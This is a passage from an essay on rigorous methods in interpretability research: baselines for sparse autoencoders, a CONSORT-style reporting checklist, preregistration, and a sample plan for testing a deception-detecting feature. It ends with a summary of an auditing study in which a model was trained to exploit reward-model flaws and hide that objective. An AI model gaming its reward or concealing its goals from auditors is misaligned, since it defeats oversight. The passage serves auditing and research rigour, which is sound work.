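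Another reply is that better metrics can detect the difference. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) studies image models, for which people have already labelled thousands of pictures with attributes such as "striped belly". To compute a matching score, the researchers look for up to three features that together fire on the pictures with a given label. Their second metric, TAPAScore, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, an image generator changes a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, and the researchers check whether the features matched to "spotted" switch on and those matched to "plain" switch off.

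Both metrics fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero. Three existing metrics did worse. One hardly changed, one failed on the bird pictures but worked on everyday scenes, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that untrained SAEs match more labels as they get bigger, because they have more features to choose from. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's, which any author could do with any metric.

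This is good evidence that human labels and controlled changes help. But the study compared against a completely untrained SAE, which is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder and a frozen decoder, and did not include the frozen baselines. It also used a trained image model throughout, so it tests what the SAE learned rather than what the image model learned.

The random baselines mostly compare averages, so they also provide little evidence about any single feature. When Heap and colleagues plotted features one by one, only the trained model had features that fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions. An author with a feature like that has a good answer to the random-network objection, provided the comparison is fair. An author who picked the feature as the best of 16,384 should compare it with the best of 16,384 from a random network, not with an average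 one.

### Prompts, probes and word counts

A feature can beat every random baseline and still be a poor choice for a task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text, and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. The comparison covered two sizes of Gemma 2, two layers of each, and 500 concepts per layer, taken from the published labels of SAE features. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by language models. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2, as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

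| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs scored 0.695 on detection when the team relied on published labels to choose a feature, but 0.917 when it used the 144 examples instead. Much of the problem therefore lay in the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to miss abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. It benefits from patterns in machine-written text, which suggests that the test was fairly easy. Without this baseline, the 0.917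 would look like evidence that SAEs give access to the model's concepts.

The table also shows why one baseline isn't enough. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so an author could make SAEs look good at steering by truthfully reporting that they beat linear probes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had been unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They removed rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept up to 50 of the best-matching pairs of feature and tag for each forum. They then tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but trailed prompting. That result is weaker than the claim in the paper's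 subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. When they reran prompting on their own concepts, it also improved, probably because the tags are simpler than the old labels, so LoRA might have improved too. They also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept. Better labels and easier concepts may both explain the gain, and the study cannot show how much each contributed.

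The reply is more convincing about labels than about control. When the judge rated only whether the concept appeared in the answer, SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting, so the new labels mostly describe what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They also argue that prompting is a hard standard to meet because developers train models to follow prompts. That objection is fair if the claim is that a label is correct, but it doesn't help someone selling a steering tool, because customers can write a prompt for free.

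### Which comparison a claim needs

A null model or baseline should lack only the factor claimed to explain the result. A claim that the result comes from the model's training requires comparison with an untrained model, and a claim that it comes from access to the model's internals requires comparison with a method without that access.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| This feature is linked to the concept. | Shuffled labels, with the whole search repeated each time |
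| The model learned to represent the concept. | The same network with random weights; keep the trained embeddings if the claim is about later layers |
| This SAE found the model's features. | An untrained SAE and the three frozen baselines, with several seeds |
| Adding this direction changes the behaviour. | Random directions of the same length, and directions from other features |
| This circuit is the mechanism. | The same search on random networks, and interventions that separate it from other circuits that fit |
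| This tool is useful. | The cheapest methods for the same job, such as a prompt, a linear probe or word counts, on the same cases |

Authors should report the score from the random model or simple baseline next to their own wherever the result appears, including in the abstract. A probe can predict sentiment better than chance and still do no better than it does on a random network.

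## A trial-style checklist and flow diagram for interpretability reports

Medical researchers have spent thirty years on a similar problem with reports of randomised trials. These trials assign patients to treatments by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Doctors cannot inspect a trial themselves, and reports often leave out the facts needed to judge it. In 1996, trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a list of what every trial report should contain.

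### What CONSORT asks for

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trial reports indexed in December 2006, of which 47% did not define the main outcome and 56% did not explain the number of patients. Two-thirds did not say how the researchers had produced the random sequence, and three-quarters did not say how they had kept it hidden. Each of these omissions can hide a bias. Authors who never define a main outcome may have measured ten outcomes and led with the most favourable. Doctors who can see which treatment comes next may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. The reports in the sample appeared ten years after the first CONSORT checklist, so the checklist had not solved the problem by then.

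The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version and has 30 items. Authors must say who could join the trial and describe the treatment and the comparison in enough detail for others to repeat them. They must define each outcome, including when they measured it and how they combined the measurements. They can put this information anywhere in the article, but Hopewell, Chan and colleagues recommend submitting a completed checklist that shows where each item is.

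CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which tracks participants through enrolment, allocation to groups, follow-up and analysis. For each group, authors report how many people were assigned, how many received the intended treatment and how many were analysed, with the reasons for any losses. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 60 finish the course and 45 of those improve. The success rate is 75% among those who finished but 45% among those who started. If the other 40 stopped because the drug made them ill, the 75% figure is misleading, and the diagram would show readers how many dropped out and why.

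For the 2025 revision, 317 people rated possible changes in the first round of a survey, and 30 experts then discussed the results over two days. They added seven items, revised three and deleted one. A new section on open science covers registration, the trial's protocol and analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. Under other additions, authors report how they looked for harms, whom they counted in each analysis, how they handled missing data and how they delivered the treatment in practice. Under a revised item, they report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes that were not in the plan.

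Hopewell, Chan and colleagues stress that CONSORT does not tell researchers how to run a trial and is not a tool for grading one. A badly designed trial can satisfy all 30 items, and readers can then see that the design is bad.

### Evidence that the checklist improves reporting

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT on 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the team had chosen. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain how the researchers hid the random sequence (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). They were about 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size or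 how the researchers produced the sequence, but no better at describing the treatment.

None of the evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random, so endorsing journals may have had better editors. Three of the review's five authors also led the CONSORT group, but they concluded that reporting remained inadequate. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* cites a count from 2009 in which only 263 of 469 trials (56%) included a flow diagram.

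Researchers later ran randomised trials of ways to get authors to follow the guidelines. The percentages in the table are the average share of checked items that reports covered adequately.

| What the researchers tried | Reports analysed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert checks eight items and asks authors for what is missing | 24 | 7.01 of 8 items | 5.68 of 8 items |
| An email reminds peer reviewers of ten CONSORT items | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
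| A similar email about the guideline for trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| A website gives authors a checklist tailored to their trial | 197 | 51% | 47% |
| Authors get a writing template with the items built in | 37 | 57% | 50% |

Only the expert made a clear difference. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) estimated the gain at 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), after allowing for how complete the manuscripts were at the start. The expert spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. The study was small, with one journal and one expert, and the team had to estimate the final scores of six manuscripts that the journal rejected.

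Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested the reminder emails in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, and both trials were large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues tested the tailored checklist. Authors chose the wrong version of CONSORT for almost a quarter of the manuscripts analysed, and many other manuscripts they registered did not report a randomised trial at all. The template study, *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025), is less informative because only 37 of the 130 authors enrolled sent back a manuscript. It also describes an earlier trial in which a writing tool did help, but the participants in that trial were students who wrote sections of a report from a published protocol in an organised session.

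A checklist therefore seems to work best when someone compares it with the manuscript and asks for what is missing. Who would enforce this for interpretability research is a separate question, but the evidence already favours a short list of items that an outsider can check quickly.

### Spin

An author can report every number and still describe the result too favourably. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) calls this "spin". It means any reporting, whatever the motive, that presents a treatment as beneficial when the main outcome showed no statistically significant difference, or that distracts readers from that fact.

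The study examined 72 such reports, according to MinnPost (2010). It found spin in 29% of the results sections, 43% of the discussions and 50% of the conclusions, as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?*. Spin was therefore most common in the conclusions, which busy readers turn to first. The abstract of the invented interpretability demonstration likewise overstated its result.

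Researchers have since found spin in many kinds of medical study. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that measured it. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts of 93 heart-disease trials whose main outcome was not significant. That rate doesn't apply to trials in general, because authors with a clear success have less reason to embellish it. In 2026, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* still found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. Authors described nonsignificant findings as "encouraging" or wrote of a "trend toward improvement".

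Spin also affects expert readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment with 300 clinicians, including trial investigators and some who had written trial reports. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without. All the abstracts came from cancer trials whose main outcome was not significant, but the clinicians who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial.

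The second most common form of spin in the myeloma trials was emphasising a secondary outcome. The invented team did much the same when it led with the 94% from its 50 strongest cases. A rule about what abstracts must report could help. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a study of five medical journals from 2006 to 2009, the period in which CONSORT issued separate guidance on abstracts. The average number of required facts per abstract rose over those years, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the guidance caused the rise.

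### Checklists for AI research

Medicine already has a version of CONSORT for trials of AI products, such as software that reads scans. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI in 2020. Its developers began with 29 candidate items, surveyed 103 people, held a two-day meeting with 31 people, and tested the draft with 34. They added 14 items to the standard list. These cover, for example, the skills users of the AI need, where it fits into clinical work, and how the researchers handled its inputs and outputs.

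*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* later checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements. Much of this good reporting may have causes other than CONSORT-AI, since only 10 of the trials reported using it and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Authors often left out details such as the version of the algorithm. Interpretability authors need to state the model version because a feature found in one version may not exist in the next.

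REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist for studies in any field that use machine learning to reach scientific conclusions. It is based on a consensus of 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences, which shows that people from very different fields can agree on one list. It is for authors planning a study as well as for reviewers and journals. But it covers studies that use a model as a tool to learn about something else, whereas interpretability research studies the model itself.

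No agreed CONSORT extension for interpretability appears to exist as of December 2026. The 2025 CONSORT statement lists about twenty extensions, none for interpretability, but it also omits CONSORT-AI, so the list is incomplete. Better evidence comes from Lan and colleagues, who wrote in June 2026 that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. A smaller group may have drafted an extension, but an agreed standard would need the kind of surveys and meetings that produced CONSORT-AI.

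Researchers have proposed some of the parts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* has a five-field checklist for autointerpretability scores, and Lin and Liu have a disclosure protocol for causal claims. Lan and colleagues list common pitfalls with a check for each, and also built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit contains evidence on ten points. When they ran it on a short description of the indirect-object circuit, the description passed eight points, including null baselines, but failed two because it lacked information on whether the circuit changed with the random seed or with arbitrary choices made while trimming it. The tool uses only the written account, so it can find missing tests but can't check whether the account is true.

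### Fifteen items for an interpretability report

Most items in a trial checklist have a natural counterpart in interpretability. The treatment corresponds to the interpretability method with all its settings, the control group to a null model or simple baseline, and outcomes to metrics. Eligibility rules correspond to filters, such as a requirement that a feature fire in at least ten passages. Participants are harder to match, because an interpretability study usually samples both features and inputs. The checklist has separate items for each, since a team can draw its features at random and still test them on badly chosen text.

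In an interpretability checklist, CONSORT's item on harms becomes an item on failures and false readings. For example, an auditor might trust a deception probe that misses a lie, or a feature label that describes only the feature's strongest activations. Under CONSORT, researchers report how they looked for harms as well as what they found. Interpretability researchers should do the same for failures, because seeing none means little if nobody tried to cause one.

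In the last column of the table, "published" means the item comes at least partly from an existing interpretability proposal. "New" means the item is newly adapted from CONSORT 2025, and the column gives the number of the original CONSORT item.

| Item | What to report | Fault it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim wording | In the abstract, whether the claim is an observation, prediction, intervention, mechanism or usefulness; the assumptions behind any causal claim | Presenting a steering result as the discovery of a mechanism | Published: Lin and Liu |
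| 2. Materials | Exact model version, SAE, code, prompts and random seeds | A result that nobody else can repeat | Published: Lan and colleagues |
| 3. Interests | Who paid for the work; whether the authors or their employer sell the method | Mistaking a seller's test for an independent one | New: 5 |
| 4. Changes of plan | Metrics, filters and analyses added after seeing results | Presenting a lucky find as a planned test | New: 10 |
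| 5. Inputs | Name, size and domain of each corpus; every prompt template | A label that holds for only one kind of text | Published: *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
| 6. Features | How many were available, how the authors sampled them, and every filter | A pass rate that covers only the easy features | New: 12 |
| 7. Method | Layer, dictionary size, type of ablation, steering strength; the models that wrote and scored labels | Comparing results from different procedures | Published: *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*; Lan and colleagues |
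| 8. Comparison | A null model and the cheapest rival method, with the same filters | A score that a random network would also get | Published: Lan and colleagues |
| 9. Main metric | One metric named as the main one, with its formula and pass mark; all the others tried | Leading with the most flattering of several metrics | New: 14 |
| 10. Amount of data | Numbers of features, passages, repeat draws and training runs, with reasons | Mistaking noise for a difference | Published: *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
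| 11. Blinding | Whether raters knew which examples came from the real model | Raters who find the patterns they expect | New: 20 |
| 12. Flow | How many features or prompts remained at each stage, and why the others dropped out | A missing denominator | New: 22 |
| 13. Results | Scores for the method and its comparison, each with a margin of error; a measure of stability across repeats | Relying on one lucky run | Published: *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
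| 14. Failures | How the authors looked for errors; counts of missed cases, false alarms and side effects | A tool that seems reliable because nobody counted its errors | Published: Lan and colleagues |
| 15. Displayed examples | How the authors chose them, with a random sample alongside | Mistaking a showcase example for a typical one | New: no CONSORT equivalent |

"Not done" is an acceptable answer to any item. CONSORT likewise encourages trial authors to say when they did not do something. The team with the made-up references could answer items 8 and 9 in a sentence each, and readers would then know not to rely on its 94%.

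### The flow diagram

Suppose a company releases an SAE with 16,384 features and says they are easy to interpret. It tests the features on 10 million tokens and counts a label as a pass if it scores at least 0.8 on a detection test. In a flow diagram, each row below would be a box with an arrow to the next, and the features that dropped out would go in a box at the side.

| Stage | Features left | Features that dropped out |
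|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 16,384 | |
| Active on the corpus | 15,000 | 1,384 never fired |
| Sampled | 2,000 | 13,000 not drawn in a random sample |
| Enough examples to score | 1,400 | 600 fired in fewer than ten passages |
| Passed | 420 | 980 scored below 0.8 |
| Shown in the announcement | 12 | 408 passed, but the company did not choose them |

The company sampled 2,000 features but could not score 600 of them. Of the 1,400 it scored, 420 passed, so it could truthfully announce a pass rate of 30%, although only 21% of the sampled features passed. Trial researchers must likewise choose whether to count patients who drop out, and under the CONSORT guidelines they should report which patients they counted.

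The 30% describes only the features common enough to test. Applying it to the whole sample assumes that rare features are as easy to label as common ones, which nobody has checked. The 21% is the share of the whole sample that the company has shown to pass. If all 600 unscored features had also passed, the share would be 51%, so the true figure is between 21% and 51%. A company can narrow this range by running more text through the model until the rare features have enough examples to score.

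In real studies the losses can be larger. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, requiring ten examples per feature removed 51% of the features from one model, Apertus-8B. A 30% pass rate among scored features would then be about 15% of the sample. The number of features lost also depends on the corpus. In the study's smaller model, 258 features fired at least once on a general collection of text, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

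Readers can't tell this from the 12 displayed features, because all 12 passed. A random 12 from the sample would include only two or three that did.

A trial diagram has a column for each group, so an interpretability diagram needs a second column for the null model. Suppose the company also trains an SAE on a network with random weights and samples 2,000 active features from it. Of these, 1,800 have enough examples to be scored, and 360 pass. The pass rate among scored features is 30% for the real model and 20% for the random one. Among all sampled features, the rates are 21% and 18%. The gap is smaller because the ten-passage filter removed more features from the real model than from the random one. A report that gave only the pass rates among scored features would hide this effect, which accounts for most of the difference between them.

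Studies that select inputs also need a diagram for the inputs. The study of made-up references, for example, would need one for its questions and another for its features.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

The checklist for interpretability reports can be shorter than CONSORT's, at least until companies or regulators use interpretability results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most interpretability studies have no patients, and a mislabeled feature usually wastes other researchers' time. If a trial report leaves out a side effect, however, people may take a harmful drug, and researchers cannot easily repeat the trial to check.

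Interpretability experiments are also easy to repeat. When authors release the model and code, a sceptic can often rerun the test in an afternoon, which is more useful than any description of it. Item 2 may therefore do more good than the other fourteen. But easy reruns also let authors try fifty versions and report one, which few trial researchers can do. Outsiders cannot rerun experiments on a company's private model, so the written report of those experiments matters as much as it does in medicine.

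Interpretability researchers rarely assign anything at random, and they often don't need to. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, so trials compare groups that random assignment has made similar. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and compare the outputs. CONSORT's items on producing and hiding the random sequence therefore have no counterpart in the table. Drawing 2,000 features at random lets the company generalise to the other active features, but it doesn't show what causes what. Researchers do need random assignment when they test whether a tool is useful by giving it to some auditors and not others, and they could then follow CONSORT almost word for word.

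The most serious difference is that much interpretability work is exploratory. The researchers who found the first circuits could not have named a main metric in advance, because they didn't know what they were looking for. Lan and colleagues discuss the related objections that it is too early for standards and that methods change too fast. They reply that a first draft would at least show where researchers disagree, and that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last. Their reply is more convincing for some items than for others. Details about SAEs may be out of date in a few years, but readers will still need to know how many cases the authors examined and what they compared them with.

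CONSORT requires authors to state the type of trial, and "exploratory" is one of the options. Interpretability researchers could likewise write "exploratory" under item 4 and "none planned" under item 9. They would still report how many features they searched, because other researchers can use that number to judge how likely the finding is to survive a test on new data.

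## Preregistration: fixing the test before seeing the result

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypotheses and the data and analysis they will use before seeing any results. They file this plan on a website that dates it, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. They can keep it private until they publish, and readers can then compare it with the paper. Authors can also report on a checklist which analyses they planned and which they added later, but readers have to trust their answers, and even honest authors can easily forget what they expected before the results came in.

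Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, distinguish two habits that the plan exposes. Researchers who are fishing keep their hypothesis and vary the experiment until the results support it, while those who are "harking" (hypothesising after the results are known) keep the experiment and change the hypothesis. The team in the invented demonstration was fishing when it tried three metrics and led with the 94%. If it had committed beforehand to measuring the share of bad answers in which the feature is active, its headline figure would have been 40%.

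In a registered report, a journal reviews the researchers' plan before they collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers do what they said. Preregistering a plan without this review brings no such promise, so a disappointing result may still go unpublished. Reviewers of a registered report can also correct a bad design before the experiment begins, and researchers can still add exploratory analyses at the end. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts over 300 journals that have since adopted it.

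### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of a set of registered reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in each of a random sample of ordinary papers. *Study preregistration* used a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit, which studies supposed psychic abilities.

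| Field | Positive results without registration | Positive results with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large US heart trials, main outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Psychology, first hypothesis | 96% of 152 papers | 44% of 71 registered reports |
| Parapsychology, all hypotheses | 95 of 204 (47%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the trials' researchers had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of these trials could have reported a success, much as the earlier ones did.

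All three comparisons are observational, so they cannot show that registration caused the difference, as Kaplan and Irvin say of their own study. Routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The share of reports with a flow diagram also rose from 17% to 56%, so other reporting rules were taking effect at the same time. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the public registry opened in 2000, so many probably registered when they were already under way. In psychology, researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. A matched comparison found about as many positive results in psychology studies preregistered without a journal's review of the plan as in ordinary studies.

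Most scientists think parapsychology has nothing to find, so its figures serve as a kind of null model for research methods. Registered studies had a much lower rate of positive results, but 16% is still three times what chance alone would give at the usual threshold. The excess may come from flexibility that registration did not remove, or from selective reporting, since only 38 of the 53 registered confirmatory studies had posted results.

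Registration also fails if nobody reads the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against their protocols or registry entries. They found undeclared differences in 58 (87%). This practice is called outcome switching, in which authors drop planned outcomes, add new ones, or swap a main outcome with a minor one. Reports contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes that authors did not declare as new. The 87% includes small lapses as well as serious ones, and authors reported 76% of main outcomes correctly. But all five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which allow such changes only if authors declare them.

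Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, and few reviewers will spend that long unprompted.

### What machine learning has tried

Machine learning researchers already hold back a test set, but this doesn't stop them from choosing which result to report. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how many re-posts a social media post will get. If researchers predict only whether it will get at least ten, they can reach nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts do. If they predict the number itself, using the same data and model, they explain about 35% of the variance. Both results hold on new data, so researchers who try both can publish only the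 first and present it as a success.

Hofman and colleagues therefore propose a two-part form. Before training, researchers state the question, data, metrics and baselines. Before testing, they describe the finished model, say whether they have already used the test data, and list any changes to the first part. Six PhD students who did machine learning research tried the form in a 90-minute exercise, using survey data about depression in teenagers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one choice. When the interviewers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that would have reused the test data, although all six knew what a test set was for. An exercise this small and short is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

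van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, wrote similar questions for research on language processing. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration at all. Some of their questions concern error analysis, in which people read a system's outputs and sort its mistakes. Researchers should say beforehand which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs and how many people will judge them. Interpretability researchers who label features by reading passages could answer the same questions.

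A workshop at NeurIPS tried preregistration. Authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the argument and the design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a small computer vision trial in 2019 and a pilot in 2020 that preceded their 2021 edition. The proceedings of the pilot, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, contain 23 papers. dblp's page *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021, and Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the workshops had apparently not changed practice.

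### Interpretability studies with a plan

In 2026 several interpretability papers fixed their tests in advance. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) set out to show that planes defined by active SAE features have more holonomy, a measure of how far a direction turns on its way around a closed loop. It found the reverse. The verdict depended only on where the confidence interval fell relative to a threshold chosen beforehand, so the author could not have presented the reversal as the original prediction.

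*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which revisits the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, had two abstracts written before the main run, one for each possible outcome. Its authors log every deviation, its date, and whether they had already seen the result it affected. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) attributes three of its most useful results to pass thresholds set in advance. When a claim misses such a threshold, authors cannot quietly weaken it and have to ask what went wrong. After one such miss, the paper's authors learned that attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, gave scores that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

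Other papers include both planned and unplanned work but distinguish between them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or done afterwards under a rule written before the result. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of autointerpretability scoring, appends each outcome to the plan without editing the rules. The outcomes include an unresolved question and a check that nobody ran. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and reserves still-unexamined training runs for a later replication.

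These plans are weak evidence because authors mostly keep them in their own code repositories, where they can also set the dates. Some publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash proves that the plan is unaltered but not when it was written. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how language models decline to answer, describes its record as "self-attested, not a public preregistration", which is an unusually frank disclosure. Its outside time stamp shows only that the plan existed before grading, when some of the model's outputs already existed. Filing the same document on a public registry would take a few minutes and remove most of the doubt.

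### From exploration to a frozen test

Researchers can hardly write a plan for a feature they have not found yet, so they need to explore first. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich et al., 2024) describes an approach in which researchers try many analyses, choose one, and publish it only if exactly the same analysis works on independent data. In medicine, setting patients aside for the second test leaves fewer for the first, but interpretability researchers can usually get more text. Adapted for interpretability, the procedure has four steps.

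1. **Explore freely.** Use one set of inputs to search features, read passages and try metrics. If the claim is about a whole dictionary or a labelling method, set aside some of the features as well as some of the inputs.
2. **Freeze everything that could change the answer.** This means the feature's description, the metric and its pass mark, the activation threshold, the null model, and the rules for excluding cases. File the plan on a public registry.
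3. **Test once on new data.** A team that finds a bug may have to run the test again, but it should report both runs.
4. **Report every deviation,** with the reason and whether the team had seen the result when it made the change.

If the new test fails, the team can return to the first step, but the data from the failed test then become exploration data, and the next attempt needs new test data.

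### A sample plan

Suppose a team has found a feature that seems to fire when a chat model lies. Its plan could fit on one page.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 7302 detects deception in this version of the model. This is a prediction, with no claim about mechanism. |
| Lie | A false answer under pressure to a question that the model gets right in at least nine of ten neutral trials |
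| Honest answer | The right answer to such a question, under the same kinds of pressure |
| Exploration data | 300 answers, none of which appear in the test |
| Test data | New prompts in a fixed random order, until the team has 200 lies and 200 honest answers or has used 5,000 prompts |
| Threshold | The feature flags an answer if its activation exceeds 3.0 on any token of the answer. |
| Exclusions | Refusals, and answers on which two raters disagree. The raters do not see the activations. |
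| Main metric | Share of lies flagged minus share of honest answers flagged |
| Comparisons | The best feature from the same search on a copy of the model with random weights; a classifier that counts words. The team tunes both on the exploration data. |
| Supports the claim | The 95% confidence interval for the main metric is entirely above 40 points, and the interval for the feature's lead over each comparison is entirely above zero. |
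| Counts against it | The first interval is entirely below 40 points, or either comparison does at least as well. |
| Anything else | Unresolved, including too few lies after 5,000 prompts |

The honest answers come from prompts that also tempt the model to lie. Otherwise the feature could pass by detecting the temptation.

The sample size follows from the margin of error. If the feature flags a share *p* of the lies and a share *q* of the honest answers, with *n* of each, then

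margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* )

With *n* = 200, the margin is at most about 10 points. If the feature really flags 70% of lies and 10% of honest answers, the team can expect a gap of 60 points, give or take 8, which easily clears the 40-point mark. With only 50 of each, the margin would be 15 points, and the same feature would fall short of the 40-point mark about a quarter of the time.

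Suppose the feature flags 90 of the 200 lies and 30 of the 200 honest answers. The gap is 30 points, with an interval from about 22 to 38. The whole interval is below the 40-point mark, so the result counts against the claim. Without a plan, the team could have reported that the feature is three times as likely to fire on a lie as on an honest answer, which is true. The 40-point mark is a judgement, and another team might choose 30, but the team has to choose before seeing the result.

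Passing the test would not show that the feature is a useful alarm. If 1% of a model's answers are lies, a detector that flags 70% of lies and 10% of honest answers will have a false alarm rate of about 93% among the answers it flags. Showing that the feature is useful would require a different plan, with test data in which lies are as rare as in practice.

### Blind auditing games

A related kind of test, the blind auditing game, fixes the right answer in advance. One group trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour, and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained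 the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others, though they had never rewarded it for doing so.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model. Three found its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could chat with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective.

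The organisers already knew the answer, so the investigators could not redefine success afterwards. This makes the game a stronger test than a gallery of features that look meaningful, but it is less informative about any single tool. The successful teams had several kinds of access, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The four teams also examined only one model, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. To test a tool, organisers could assign it to half of the teams at random, use many models and register the scoring rule beforehand. A later audit benchmark for natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, also uses planted behaviours.

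### Objections

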